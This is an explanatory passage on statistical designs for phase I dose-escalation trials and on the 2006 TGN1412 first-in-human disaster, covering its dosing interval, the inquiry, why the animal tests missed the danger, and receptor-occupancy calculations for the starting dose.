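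In a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib, doctors allowed a dose only if the model gave less than a 25 percent chance that its toxicity risk exceeded 33 percent. They treated 19 patients at 300 to 750 mg, saw two dose-limiting toxicities and chose 750 mg, for which that chance was 7.3 percent. Burnett and colleagues warn that the method can raise the dose even when the latest patient has had a toxicity, so a team that wants coherence, meaning no increase right after a toxicity, has to add that restriction.

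The Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, needs no calculation during the trial. Doctors compare the share of patients with toxicities at the current level with two fixed boundaries, and go up if it is below the lower one, down if it is above the upper one and otherwise stay. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* explains that the boundaries come from three possible values of the true risk: the target φ, a value φ₁ that is clearly too low and a value φ₂ that is clearly too high. If all three are equally likely beforehand, the best lower boundary is the observed share that fits φ and φ₁ equally well:

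λ = ln[(1−φ₁)/(1−φ)] / ln[φ(1−φ₁)/(φ₁(1−φ))]

Replacing φ₁ with φ₂ gives the upper boundary. With a target of 30 percent and outer values of 18 and 42 percent, the boundaries are 23.6 and 35.8 percent. If one of three patients has a toxicity (33 percent), the dose stays the same, as in the 3+3 rule. The dose also stays the same after two toxicities in six patients, when the 3+3 rule would end the trial. The boundaries work for a cohort of any size, which helps when a fourth patient enrols or one drops out, because the 3+3 rule has no instruction for four or five patients.

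### Waiting for side effects

All these designs depend on knowing whether each patient has had a toxicity, so the protocol sets an observation period, usually the first cycle of treatment. Norris (2025), in *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols That Extend Naturally to Admit Titration*, puts it at around a month. Observation takes up most of the timetable. If three patients start a week apart and the doctors watch the last one for four weeks, each dose level takes six weeks and five levels take 30. Patients who volunteer in the meantime have to wait.

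Time-to-event designs, such as the TITE-CRM, let the trial continue while some results are still pending. They count a patient partway through the window as a partial observation. If the dose has a toxicity risk of p and the patient has gone a fraction w of the window without a toxicity, the patient contributes a factor of 1 − wp to the likelihood, instead of the 1 − p for a completed window. At a risk of 25 percent, a patient halfway through contributes 0.875, compared with 0.75 for one who has finished. The partial result is weaker evidence of safety because it lowers the weight of the riskier curves less. A toxicity counts in full as soon as it occurs.

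This makes it practical to use a longer window, which catches later side effects. But the simplest weights assume that toxicities are spread evenly over the window. If most occur in the last week, a patient's being well at the halfway point is little evidence of safety, and the model will underestimate the risk. No weighting can account for harm that begins after the window closes.

### How the designs compare

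Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, simulated trials in which the third dose level had the target risk of 20 percent. They used three curves. The risk one level higher was 71 percent on the steepest, 42 percent on the middle one and 34 percent on the shallowest. The table gives the results in that order:

| Design | Trials that chose the right dose (%) | Patients dosed too high (%) | Average or planned patients |
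|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 68 / 49 / 37 | 18 / 23 / 24 | 13–15 |
| 5+5 | 69 / 58 / 45 | 16 / 21 / 23 | 23–27 |
| Continual reassessment | 76 / 74 / 54 | 9 / 15 / 16 | 21–24 |
| Overdose control | 70 / 57 / 40 | 12 / 30 / 36 | 21–24 |
| BOIN | 72 / 59 / 40 | 9 / 13 / 13 | 21–24 |

The continual reassessment method found the right dose most often on all three curves, though part of its lead over 3+3 comes from treating more patients. The 5+5 rule, which is similar to 3+3 but uses cohorts of five, did about as well as BOIN with slightly more patients. Overdose control did surprisingly poorly, giving too high a dose to more than a third of patients on the shallowest curve. This may reflect the settings, because the program Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used can relax the limit α as the trial goes on. A strict limit can make a design too cautious. In the simulations in *A hybrid design for dose‐finding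 oncology clinical trials*, a related design often stopped too early when the lowest dose was the right one.

The continual reassessment method's advantage over 3+3 does not come only from using more patients. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper on kidney disease, simulated four doses with toxicity risks of 0, 30, 40 and 60 percent. The continual reassessment method chose the 30 percent dose in 62 percent of trials, with about 12 patients each, while 3+3 chose it in 35 percent. Half of the 3+3 trials chose the dose with no risk. This is consistent with the escalation formula, which gives 3+3 a 0.51 probability of stopping escalation at a dose with a 30 percent risk.

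The continual reassessment method can lose its advantage over the 3+3 rule when a trial has few dose levels. Hinsley, in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with three dose levels and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 rule chose the correct dose 46 percent of the time on average, and the continual reassessment method did so between 36 and 49 percent of the time, depending on the initial guesses and the cohort size. The accuracy of those guesses matters more when there is little trial data to correct them.

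### Why doctors still use 3+3

Jaki and colleagues cite a review in which 97 percent of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used the 3+3 rule. Wheeler and colleagues cite another, covering 2008 to 2014, in which only 5.4 percent used a model. Doctors can explain 3+3 in a minute and run it without a statistician, whereas a model-based trial needs weeks of simulation beforehand. Some doctors also fear that they could not overrule a model, though the ssHHT doctors overruled theirs after the first cohort.

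The rule is also simple enough to check. Norris and Triska wrote it as a computer program and listed all 46 courses that a trial with two dose levels can take. They also note that a trial following the rule can never record more than four dose-limiting toxicities at one level. Teams that use a model can list the possible decisions for the next few cohorts, but the number of cases grows quickly.

Even so, Norris later found a new flaw in the 3+3 rule. He ranked possible trial results by how safe they show the drug to be, and found that the rule can recommend a lower dose after safer results.

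### When a higher dose does not work better

The search for the maximum tolerated dose rests on the assumption that a more toxic dose is more effective. This is reasonable for drugs that poison dividing cells. But many newer cancer drugs work by blocking a particular molecule, and once they have blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose can add little. In the simplest model, a drug occupies a share C/(C + K) of its target, where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half the target. At nine times K, the drug occupies 90 percent of its target. Doubling the concentration raises this only to about 95 percent, while side effects in other tissues may keep growing.

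For some of these drugs, the trial never reaches a maximum tolerated dose. Others have side effects that doctors do not count as dose-limiting but that wear patients down over months of treatment. A patient may be able to stand a month of diarrhoea but not a year of it, so observing patients for one month does not show whether they can tolerate the drug for longer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up Project Optimus to change how companies choose cancer doses. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a move from the maximum tolerated dose to the optimal biological dose, which takes both benefit and safety into account. The FDA's guidance of August 2024 recommends that companies compare several doses, preferably with patients assigned at random, before they seek approval. The agency recognised the BOIN dose-finding design as fit for purpose in 2021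 and issued broader guidance on Bayesian methods in 2026.

Comparing the benefits of two doses takes many more patients than looking for toxicity. Suppose 20 patients receive each dose and about 30 percent respond to each. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a real loss of benefit at the lower dose. The FDA does not require these comparisons to prove that one dose is better, which allows smaller trials but leaves much of the choice to judgement.

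The new aim also makes it harder to pick a trial design, and Tang and colleagues tested whether language models could help. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, descriptions of 617 cancer trials. With only basic information, the models chose the same class of design as the expert-approved answer 44 percent of the time on average. This rose to 87 percent when the models also had the experts' decision tree and the facts needed to use it. The expert-approved answers came from that same tree, so the second figure mainly measures how well the models follow it.

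### Adjusting the dose for each patient

A single recommended dose does not account for how much patients differ. At a dose with a 25 percent risk, a quarter of patients get too much, and many of the others could take more. One alternative is titration, in which doctors start a patient on a low dose and raise it as long as the patient tolerates it.

Some trials already do this to save time. In *Reverse swing‐M, phase 1 study of repurposing mebendazole in recurrent high‐grade glioma*, doctors planned to treat one brain cancer patient per level, doubling the dose at each step from 100 to 1,600 mg, taken three times a day. They could also raise an individual patient's dose. At the first dose-limiting toxicity, they would switch to cohorts of three and smaller steps. They capped the dose at 1,600 mg because that already meant swallowing 48 tablets a day. In the simulations by Ananthakrishnan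 and colleagues, a design that treated one patient per level until the first toxicity needed only about eight patients, but gave 43 to 49 percent of them too high a dose.

Norris wants titration to benefit the patients in the trial. His 2025 method replaces the fixed cohorts of 3+3 with a rule that safer results must never lead to a lower dose. This lets doctors enrol patients one at a time, even while earlier results are pending, and adjust each patient's dose during the trial. A basic simulation showed that such a trial is feasible, but not that patients would do better. Titration also makes it harder to tell which dose caused a toxicity, because one that appears after the third increase may be a delayed effect of an earlier dose.

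*Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (Lee and Ji, 2025) describes a trial design that bases each patient's dose on how their body handles the drug. In the model, total exposure is the dose divided by V × k, where V is the volume through which the drug spreads and k is the rate at which the body removes it. A patient who clears the drug twice as fast needs twice the dose for the same exposure. The first 21 patients go through an ordinary escalation, which cannot skip dose levels or go up when toxicities exceed the target. The next nine get individual doses. Lee and Ji report better safety and precision than with the continual reassessment method, but their simulations assume that doctors can measure or reliably predict V and k for each new patient.

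Lee's 2026 method scores toxicity on a continuous scale, whereas most designs record only whether a patient had a dose-limiting toxicity. Milder reactions can therefore give warning, as falling damping does before flutter. Lee fits the scores with flexible curves that can only rise with dose. In simulated trials with 45 patients, these curves gave the smallest average error on four of the seven dose-toxicity relationships he tried. His trials also cap each increase and never lower the dose, so a trial that overshoots the right dose cannot go back, and one that takes too many cautious steps can run out of patients before reaching it.

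## The TGN1412 trial of March 2006

In cancer trials, doctors use the results from one cohort to choose the dose for the next. The first cohort has no such results, so its safety depends on the starting dose and on how long staff wait between participants. In the first human trial of the antibody TGN1412, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, the starting dose was far too high, and staff gave it to six healthy men within about an hour. TeGenero, a small German company, developed the antibody and hired the research contractor Parexel, which ran the trial in a unit it leased at the hospital.

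### What the antibody was meant to do

T cells are white blood cells that direct and carry out much of the body's immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals before it multiplies. The first comes when its receptor recognises a fragment of foreign material on another cell, and the second when a molecule on that cell binds to CD28, a protein on the T cell's surface. Attarwala's *TGN1412* (2010) explains that the antibody bound to a different part of CD28 than the body's own molecules do and could activate T cells without any signal from the receptor. Immunologists call such an antibody a superagonist.

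TeGenero hoped to treat rheumatoid arthritis and some blood cancers with TGN1412. In animals, these antibodies mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system. The company therefore expected the drug to reduce autoimmunity, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, even though activating T cells throughout the body might seem likely to cause it.

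But most T cells carry CD28, so the target itself didn't explain why the drug should favour regulatory T cells. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) traces that belief to experiments in rodents and suggests that the failure to investigate it properly may have been the root cause of the disaster.

### From 50 mg/kg in macaques to 0.1 mg/kg in people

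TeGenero's calculation began with the NOAEL, the highest dose at which no harm is observed in an animal study. Macaques had received 50 mg per kg of body weight every week for four weeks without apparent ill effects.

The next step was to convert this to a human equivalent dose. The FDA had published a method in July 2005, which generally treats doses as equivalent if they are the same per square metre of body surface. Small animals have more surface for their weight. A typical macaque weighs about 12 kg per square metre and a typical adult about 37, so

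50 mg/kg × 12 kg/m² = 600 mg/m²

600 mg/m² ÷ 37 kg/m² ≈ 16 mg/kg

The method then divides by a safety factor of at least ten, which gave a maximum starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero reduced this by another factor of 16, to 0.1 mg/kg, so a 70 kg man would get 7 mg instead of 112 mg. Per kilogram, the dose was 500 times lower than the macaques' dose and 160 times lower than the human equivalent of that dose.

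The sponsor planned four cohorts of eight men each, with six receiving the drug and two a placebo. The median first cohort was also eight people, six of them on the drug, among the first-in-human studies in healthy volunteers for which the Royal Statistical Society obtained details.

The choice of macaques also seemed sound. TGN1412 bound to macaque CD28 about as well as to human CD28, but poorly to rodent CD28, and TeGenero believed the relevant part of the protein was identical in macaques and humans. The macaques' T cells multiplied as intended, so the drug appeared to be working in them. Levels of some cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal to each other, rose moderately, but the animals showed no symptoms. According to Pharmafile's *Learning from Northwick Park*, the animal and laboratory work met the regulatory standards of the time.

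The safety factor of 160 could protect people up to 160 times as sensitive as the macaque results implied, but it could not account for the dangerous human response, which the macaques turned out to lack. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*, notes that TeGenero's calculation made no adjustment for differences in potency between species. She also questions the habit of starting with the highest dose believed to be safe. Starting with the lowest dose likely to have any effect would have given about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the dose the men received.

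### What the reviewers asked about

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) approved the trial in early 2006, and a local ethics committee gave its final approval on 14 February. Both knew that the drug might cause a sudden, large release of cytokines. An immunologist writing on TeGenero's notepaper told the ethics committee that the risk was low but could not be ruled out, and that staff would monitor the volunteers' cytokine levels closely. In its brochure for investigators, the company also promised close monitoring but did not explain how staff would do it.

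The ethics committee asked why the volunteers' £2,000 fee was so high and whether Parexel would screen them for tuberculosis. Neither the committee nor the MHRA's medical assessor questioned the time between doses or the plan for treating a cytokine reaction. The assessor also did not ask how soon the immune test results would be available. Under the protocol, staff sent blood samples to an outside laboratory, so they could not use the results as the emergency developed.

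The volunteers' information sheet described the risk as a cytokine release that would cause a reaction like hives. It also said that "for practical reasons, the time of dosing will be staggered". The doses were staggered for convenience, not so that staff could see how one man reacted before dosing the next.

### 13 March, hour by hour

Staff began the infusions at 8 a.m. Each lasted three to six minutes. The doctors who later treated the men published a clinical report, Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Matching its patients by dose and transfer time to the Royal Statistical Society's dosing list gives the following order:

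| Time of infusion | Given | Days in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 8.4 mg | 7 |
| 08:10 | Placebo | none |
| 08:20 | 6.8 mg | 4 |
| 08:30 | 8.8 mg | 11 |
| 08:40 | 8.2 mg | 21 |
| 08:50 | 7.2 mg | 5 |
| 09:00 | 8.2 mg | 7 |
| 09:10 | Placebo | none |

Five of the six men given the drug developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. All six had lower back pain within 95 minutes, and four shivered violently. Nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea followed. Blood levels of TNF-α, a cytokine that triggers inflammation, had already risen about 600-fold after an hour.

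From late morning, roughly four hours after each infusion, the men's blood pressure fell and their hearts raced. Their temperatures reached 39.5 to 40°C. At about 1:20 p.m., the man dosed at 8:20 a.m. could no longer get enough oxygen from ordinary air. More than five hours after the infusions, staff gave the first steroids to suppress the immune reaction.

The men improved for a time, but in the evening the blood pressure of the man dosed at 8:40 fell to 65/40 and he struggled to breathe. Doctors put him on a ventilator and moved him to the hospital's intensive care unit about 12 hours after his infusion. They moved the other five men around midnight, fearing the same rapid decline.

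Over the next few hours, all six became too breathless to finish a sentence. Their kidneys were failing, and their blood was clotting abnormally throughout the body. Within eight hours of the infusions, their counts of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, had fallen by about 97 percent. In animals, the drug had raised these counts.

The intensive care doctors gave the men large doses of steroids and an antibody that blocks one of the signals T cells use to multiply. All six needed a machine to filter their blood. Four breathed with the help of pressurised masks, and two needed ventilators. The four on masks improved markedly after two days, but the two on ventilators relapsed and needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

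All six men survived. The most seriously ill man had patches of dead tissue on the fingers of both hands and on all his toes. In the first month, the men's skin peeled and their muscles were weak, and five had trouble concentrating and finding words. Doctors who followed patients for two years found cognitive deficits in all of them.

### Ten minutes between doses

The infusions were ten minutes apart, and the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion. Even if the first volunteer was the quickest to react, he could not have warned anyone before 8:50. Four of the six men had received the drug by then, and the fifth was due for his infusion that minute.

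If his headache had taken the typical 60 minutes to appear, staff would have begun dosing six more people by then, five of them with the drug.

Attarwala states that the first volunteer was already ill when staff dosed the last. This is possible, since the last man received the drug 60 minutes after the first. But Suntharalingam and colleagues give only a range of onset times for the early symptoms, not a time for each man, so their report is not enough to confirm or refute the claim.

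The protocol required only that all eight volunteers receive their infusions within two hours, and did not specify the ten-minute interval. Seven equal gaps could have been at most about 17 minutes each, far too short to see symptoms in one man before dosing the next. But Parexel could have waited 50 minutes after the first man and then dosed the others ten minutes apart, and the last infusion would have started 110 minutes after the first. Even that wait might have been too short, because no headache began sooner than 50 minutes after an infusion.

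The two men with the worst injuries received the drug 30 and 40 minutes after the first volunteer. A longer wait would probably have spared them and the other three recipients, if staff had recognised the first man's illness as a reason to stop.

A two-hour wait might not have been enough. Headaches are common in drug trials, and staff did not know who had received a placebo. After two hours they might have seen one man with a headache, back pain and nausea, and disagreed about what it meant. His falling blood pressure at around four hours would have been much harder to dismiss, and a one-day wait would have included the collapse that began at about 12 hours. A one-day gap after every volunteer would have spread the first cohort over a week. Waiting a day after the first man and then dosing the others would have added only one day.

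Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy in London, called it "madness" to give several people a completely new drug at once (Mayor 2006, *Severe adverse reactions prompt call for trial design changes*). An MHRA spokesperson replied that staff had monitored each man before dosing the next. She added that 80 percent of phase I trials did not stagger doses, because the first dose was usually about 500 times lower than the dose tested in animals.

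A working group of the Academy of Medical Sciences, by contrast, considered it usual to give one dose to one patient and then observe them for an appropriate time. The two descriptions may not conflict, because the working group was writing about antibodies, whereas the MHRA was counting all phase I trials. From September 2004 to May 2006, the agency authorised about ten phase I trials of chemical drugs for every one of a biological drug.

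The Royal Statistical Society found that the MHRA had approved only 17 first-in-human studies of biological drugs in healthy volunteers between May 2004 and October 2006, including the TGN1412 trial. Even if the other 16 all went ahead without serious harm, that record would be compatible with a risk of up to 17 percent that the next trial would seriously injure someone.

### The MHRA's inquiry

The MHRA suspended the trial the next day and published its first findings on 5 April. Tests on the same batch of the drug found no contamination, and inspectors found no fault in its manufacture. The men had received the correct dose, and Parexel had followed the approved protocol.

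The final report, on 25 May, confirmed these conclusions. It also criticised Parexel for several lapses that it did not blame for the reactions. Pincock, in *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, reports that the company had no formal arrangement for 24-hour medical cover. Attarwala also lists poor medical records, an inadequately qualified physician and a failure to make sure that the sponsor's insurance was in place.

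*Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* (Mayor, 2006) notes that the first report did not address whether staff should have dosed one volunteer at a time. Asked about this, an MHRA spokesperson said that dosing everyone within two hours had "appeared to be reasonable" because the dose was so far below those tested in animals. But waiting between volunteers is a precaution in case the animal tests are misleading. The agency relied on those same tests to justify skipping the precaution, much as Gulfstream's team relied on its predicted stall angle to dismiss the G650's rolls.

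The finding that Parexel had followed the protocol was also little help in judging the interval, since the MHRA itself had approved the two-hour limit. PharmaTimes' *MHRA verdict on TGN1412 trial finds faults* reports that the volunteers' lawyers called the final report a "whitewash" and objected that the agency had investigated a trial it had authorised. The government had by then appointed a separate expert group, under the Sheffield professor Gordon Duff, to examine how such trials should be designed and approved.

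In September, journalists obtained documents showing that staff had infused the drug 15 times faster than in an earlier safety study in monkeys, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Playing the blame game*. At the monkeys' rate, an infusion of three to six minutes would have taken 45 to 90 minutes. A slower infusion might have made the reaction milder, but the first symptoms took at least 50 minutes to appear, so each man would probably have received much of his dose before staff had any reason to stop.

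The MHRA concluded that the most likely cause was an "unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans". Pharmafile points out that some commentators turned "unpredicted" into "unpredictable", a much stronger claim. The agency had established that TeGenero's tests did not predict the reaction, but not that better tests would also have missed it.

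## What the TGN1412 safety tests missed

Better tests would have revealed the danger. By November 2006, scientists at NIBSC, the British laboratory that checks biological medicines, had reproduced the reaction to TGN1412 in human blood cells on a plastic plate. Their work and later studies point to two errors. The first was relying on macaques, in which the cells that probably caused the men's reaction could not respond to the drug. The second was that TeGenero measured the dose in milligrams per kilogram, which hid that the first dose would bind to most of the drug's target.

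Correcting either error would probably have been enough. If the macaques had reacted as people do, they would have fallen ill at low doses, and TeGenero's usual calculation would have produced a much lower starting dose. If the company had instead calculated how much of the target the drug would occupy, it would have had reason to start with a dose about a hundred times lower, even if the macaques looked healthy.

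### A matching target on the wrong cells

TeGenero chose macaques because their CD28, the T cell protein that TGN1412 binds, appeared to match the human version. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* confirmed the match by sequencing CD28 from 14 rhesus and 11 cynomolgus macaques. In all 25 animals, the part outside the cell, where the antibody attaches, was identical to the human one. The antibody also bound about equally well to human and macaque T cells.

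Peter Lachmann, an immunologist who wrote a chapter of the Royal Statistical Society's report, could find no measurement of how strongly TGN1412 bound to CD28 in either species. He argued that a matching sequence could not replace that measurement. His criticism of the safety case was fair, but judging by the later results, the measurement would only have reassured TeGenero further.

Effector memory helper T cells carry CD28 in people but lose it in cynomolgus macaques. These cells have met their target before and release cytokines quickly when activated again. In the macaques, TGN1412 therefore had nothing to bind to on the cells most likely to start a cytokine storm. *From TGN1412 to TAB08* (Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues, 2016) credits this discovery to Richard Stebbings's group at NIBSC and calls it the most important insight into why the animal tests gave no warning.

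Neither a larger macaque study nor higher doses would have helped. Baboons would have been a better choice because their effector memory cells keep CD28, although in the laboratory their blood cells release less cytokine than human cells do.

The missing CD28 may not be the whole explanation. *Signaling Signatures* also reports that macaque T cells showed no calcium response when exposed to TGN1412. A rise in calcium is an early sign that a T cell has received a signal. Most macaque T cells carry CD28, so its absence from one type of cell does not explain why the others did not respond. The macaques' CD28 differed from the human version at three points in the section that crosses the cell membrane, which might affect how the signal gets inside. But T cells did multiply in living macaques, so they cannot have been completely unresponsive.

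### The cytokines that rose in macaques

In macaques given the drug, blood levels of two cytokines, IL-5 and IL-6, rose about 9-fold at 5 mg/kg and 18-fold at 50 mg/kg, with wide differences between animals. Lachmann describes the increase as quite marked. But two cytokines that drive inflammation, TNF-α and interferon gamma, did not rise, and the animals stayed well. The investigators attached little importance to the rise in IL-5 and IL-6, which deserved more attention.

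The Royal Statistical Society criticised TeGenero's brochure for repeatedly treating the absence of a meaningful effect as a reason to proceed. A small experiment can miss a real effect, so the Society wanted researchers to assume a drug is harmful until the data rule that out. Stricter statistics alone would not have exposed the macaque problem, because the animals were unharmed. However, the investigators had seen the rise in IL-5 and IL-6 and could have followed it up in human cells.

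The theory of how the drug worked was another reason for caution. Scientists at the University of Würzburg, where the antibody originated, proposed that it first stimulates all T cells that carry CD28. The ordinary ones then release IL-2, a cytokine that makes T cells multiply. Regulatory T cells are especially sensitive to IL-2, so they multiply and restrain the rest. If this is right, the treatment begins with the general activation that doctors would want to avoid, and its safety depends on the regulatory cells restraining that activation in time. Lachmann pointed out that the balance could differ between species and between people, depending on their age or whether they had an infection.

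### Human blood cells on a plastic plate

NIBSC's *TGN1412 10 years on* describes how its scientists found a test that showed the antibody's effect on human blood cells. When they added TGN1412 to the cells in solution, the cells did not respond. They then used a hair dryer to dry the antibody onto the wells of a plastic plate and added the cells. The cells responded more strongly than they did to the laboratory's best mitogen, a chemical that stimulates immune cells. Blood cells from monkeys did not respond in this way.

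Findlay, Eastwood and colleagues (2010), in *Improved in vitro methods to predict the in vivo toxicity in man*, describe two ways of fixing the antibody to the plate, air-drying it or letting it settle from a liquid. Stebbings (2015), in *Severity of the TGN1412 trial disaster cytokine storm correlated with IL-2 release*, gives results from a later version of the test. His team coated each well with a microgram of antibody for an hour, added white blood cells from human donors and measured the cytokines they released. For comparison, the team used an inactive antibody of the same class as TGN1412 (the IgG4 control) and two drugs that cause cytokine release in patients, alemtuzumab and muromonab-CD3. The results, in picograms per millilitre, were:

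| Substance | Interferon gamma | TNF-α | IL-2 | IL-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgG4 control | 3.1 | 25 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| Alemtuzumab | 89 | 1,972 | 42 | 15 |
| Muromonab-CD3 | 18,013 | 9,855 | 2,781 | 498 |
| TGN1412 | 30,748 | 11,314 | 8,600 | 1,904 |
| Mitogen | 19,491 | 6,322 | 113 | 225 |

TGN1412 released about 900 times as much IL-2 as the control. It released about as much TNF-α as muromonab-CD3, but three times as much IL-2. Stebbings concludes that the severity of the men's reaction is associated with IL-2 release. Because so few drugs were compared, the test can rank a new antibody against known ones but cannot predict how ill a given dose will make someone. The IL-5 column is also relevant because IL-5 was one of the two cytokines that rose in the macaques, whose reaction may have been a weak form of the human one.

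*“Cytokine storm” in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (Stebbings, Findlay and colleagues, 2007) concludes that tests of this kind would have predicted the drug's toxicity. That seems right, although the NIBSC team already knew what reaction it was trying to reproduce.

One explanation for why the antibody had to be fixed to a surface is that T cells in a blood sample have not recently received signals from other cells. In the body's tissues, T cells constantly brush against other cells and receive weak signals through their receptors, but they lose these signals while circulating in the blood. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist Stimulation* explains that a CD28 superagonist works only on cells that have recently had such signals. The Würzburg scientists therefore kept blood cells crowded together for two days before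 the test, and the cells then reacted strongly to TGN1412 even in solution.

The other explanation is that the signal strengthens when antibodies on a surface hold many CD28 molecules close together. In the body, a neighbouring cell could do the same by gripping the antibody's stem, the Fc region. *Cell contact-dependent priming and Fc interaction with CD32+ immune cells* (2014) gives evidence for both explanations. Fresh blood cells responded only moderately to TGN1412, while crowded ones responded vigorously. T cells separated from the crowded mixture again responded moderately, but their response rose significantly when a second antibody linked the TGN1412 molecules together. *Living in LALA land*, a review of ways to weaken the Fc region, argues that researchers seem to have underestimated the region's part in the disaster.

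None of this explains how activated T cells damaged the men's organs. In an experiment described in Imperial College London's *Researchers propose reason for severe side-effects of Parexel clinical trial*, researchers stimulated CD28 on memory T cells and injected the cells into healthy mice. The cells immediately left the blood for the kidneys, heart, gut and other organs, where they normally go only during an infection. A similar migration might help explain why the volunteers' lymphocytes almost vanished from their blood while their organs were failing.

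### How much of the target the first dose covered

Receptor occupancy is the share of a drug's target molecules that have drug bound to them, or C/(C + K) by the same simple model as for cancer drugs. Sims worked it out for the London dose. A 70 kg man received 7 mg. One mole of the antibody weighs about 150,000 grams, so 7 mg is 46.7 nanomoles. Spread through 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that makes 18.7 nanomoles per litre (nM). K, the concentration that occupies half the target, is 1.88 nM, so

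18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 0.91

The first dose therefore occupied about 91 percent of the CD28 accessible from the blood. The British government's expert group, led by Gordon Duff, calculated an occupancy of between 86.2 and 90.9 percent. Either a dissociation constant (K) of 3 nM or a plasma volume of 4 litres would alone give the lower figure.

Sims's figure for the concentration of CD28 looks wrong. She assumes 1.9 million T cells per millilitre and 150,000 CD28 molecules on each, which comes to 0.47 nM, but her slide gives 0.95 nM. The discrepancy doesn't matter here because there is so much more antibody than CD28 that occupancy is about 90 percent with either figure.

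The same formula gives the occupancy at other doses:

| Dose (mg/kg) | Concentration (nM) | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.19 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 50% |
| 0.1 (London) | 18.7 | 91% |
| 1 | 187 | 99% |

The volunteers' dose looked tiny in milligrams per kilogram, at one five-hundredth of what the macaques had received. But it was enough to occupy most of the drug's target receptors, and a tenfold higher dose would have raised occupancy by only eight percentage points. The NIBSC team likewise concluded in its 2007 paper that the men received close to the dose at which the drug stimulates the immune system most. The investigators would have learned little about where harm begins from the planned dose increases, because most of the change in occupancy happens below the starting dose.

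A cautious level of occupancy depends on what the drug does. Sims considers 90 percent potentially acceptable for an antagonist, a drug that blocks its target, because it may have to block most of the target to work. An agonist activates its target, and activating a small share may be enough for a large effect. For an agonist of CD28, she suggests less than 10 percent occupancy, or a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg.

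Other methods also gave much lower doses than TeGenero's. In laboratory experiments published in 2003, the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Sims converts this to about 0.003 mg/kg in a person, though she notes that no one knew how the two antibodies compared in strength. In a 2006 presentation for the MHRA, *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*, Breckenridge puts the lowest dose likely to have an effect at 0.005 mg/kg. The men received 20 to 100 times these amounts.

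Even the macaque data could have supported a lower dose. Breckenridge gives 0.3 mg/kg as the highest dose that had no effect on the monkeys, harmful or otherwise. Converted by body surface area, the method TeGenero used for the 50 mg/kg dose, that is about 0.1 mg/kg in a person, which is the dose the men received. TeGenero's safety factor of 160 was calculated from the dose that did the macaques no harm, and it left no margin below the dose that had no effect on them.

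Receptor occupancy, the share of a drug's target that the drug has bound, is a limited measure of danger. At 50 mg/kg the macaques must have had nearly all their CD28 occupied, yet they stayed well. To predict the effect of that binding in people, researchers still need a species or a cell test that responds as people do.

The calculation also assumes that the antibody binds in the body as it does in a simple solution. Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008), in *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*, measured occupancy on cells using flow cytometry, which passes cells one by one through a laser beam. They found about 45 to 80 percent occupancy under the conditions of the London dose. If the same formula holds, K would be about 4.7 to 23 nM, and 10 percent occupancy would take 0.003 to 0.014 mg/kg. By this standard, the London dose would have been 7 to 36 times too high, rather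 than about 100 times. These differences show that a starting dose calculated from a single binding constant can easily be off by a factor of ten.

A low starting dose would not have eliminated the danger, because, as Sims points out, a trial that starts below the active range must enter it at some later step. She suggests that doctors consider splitting a dose over several days, for example 10 percent on the first day, 30 percent on the second and 60 percent on the third.

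### The second trial, as TAB08

TeGenero went bankrupt after the London trial, and TheraMAB took over the antibody and renamed it TAB08. TheraMAB's scientists ran the crowded-cell test on blood from healthy donors and from patients with rheumatoid arthritis and other autoimmune diseases to find the doses at which different T cells respond. Regulatory T cells responded at much lower doses than the cells that release inflammatory cytokines. In these tests, steroids eliminated the harmful cytokine response but left much of the regulatory T cell response.

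Experiments in rats, which Tyrsin and colleagues date to 2005, had already shown before the London trial that a similar antibody expanded all types of helper T cells at high doses but only the regulatory ones at low doses. Because the dose changed which cells responded as well as how strongly, a trial that started at a high dose could miss the useful range completely.

TheraMAB began its trial in healthy volunteers at a thousandth of the London dose and raised it gradually, monitoring each person carefully. Tyrsin and colleagues give the doses as 0.1 to 7 mg/kg, but the London dose was 0.1 mg/kg, so they must mean micrograms. The highest dose was therefore 7 micrograms per kilogram, a fourteenth of the London dose. By the simple formula, occupancy rose from about 1 percent at the lowest dose to 41 percent at the highest. With the K values implied by Waibler and colleagues' measurements, occupancy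 at the highest dose would have been only 5 to 22 percent.

No volunteer released inflammatory cytokines at any dose. At the highest doses, all of them briefly released IL-10, a cytokine typical of regulatory T cells. The IL-10 release suggests that the drug was working, and that inflammatory cytokines were not absent simply because the doses were too small.

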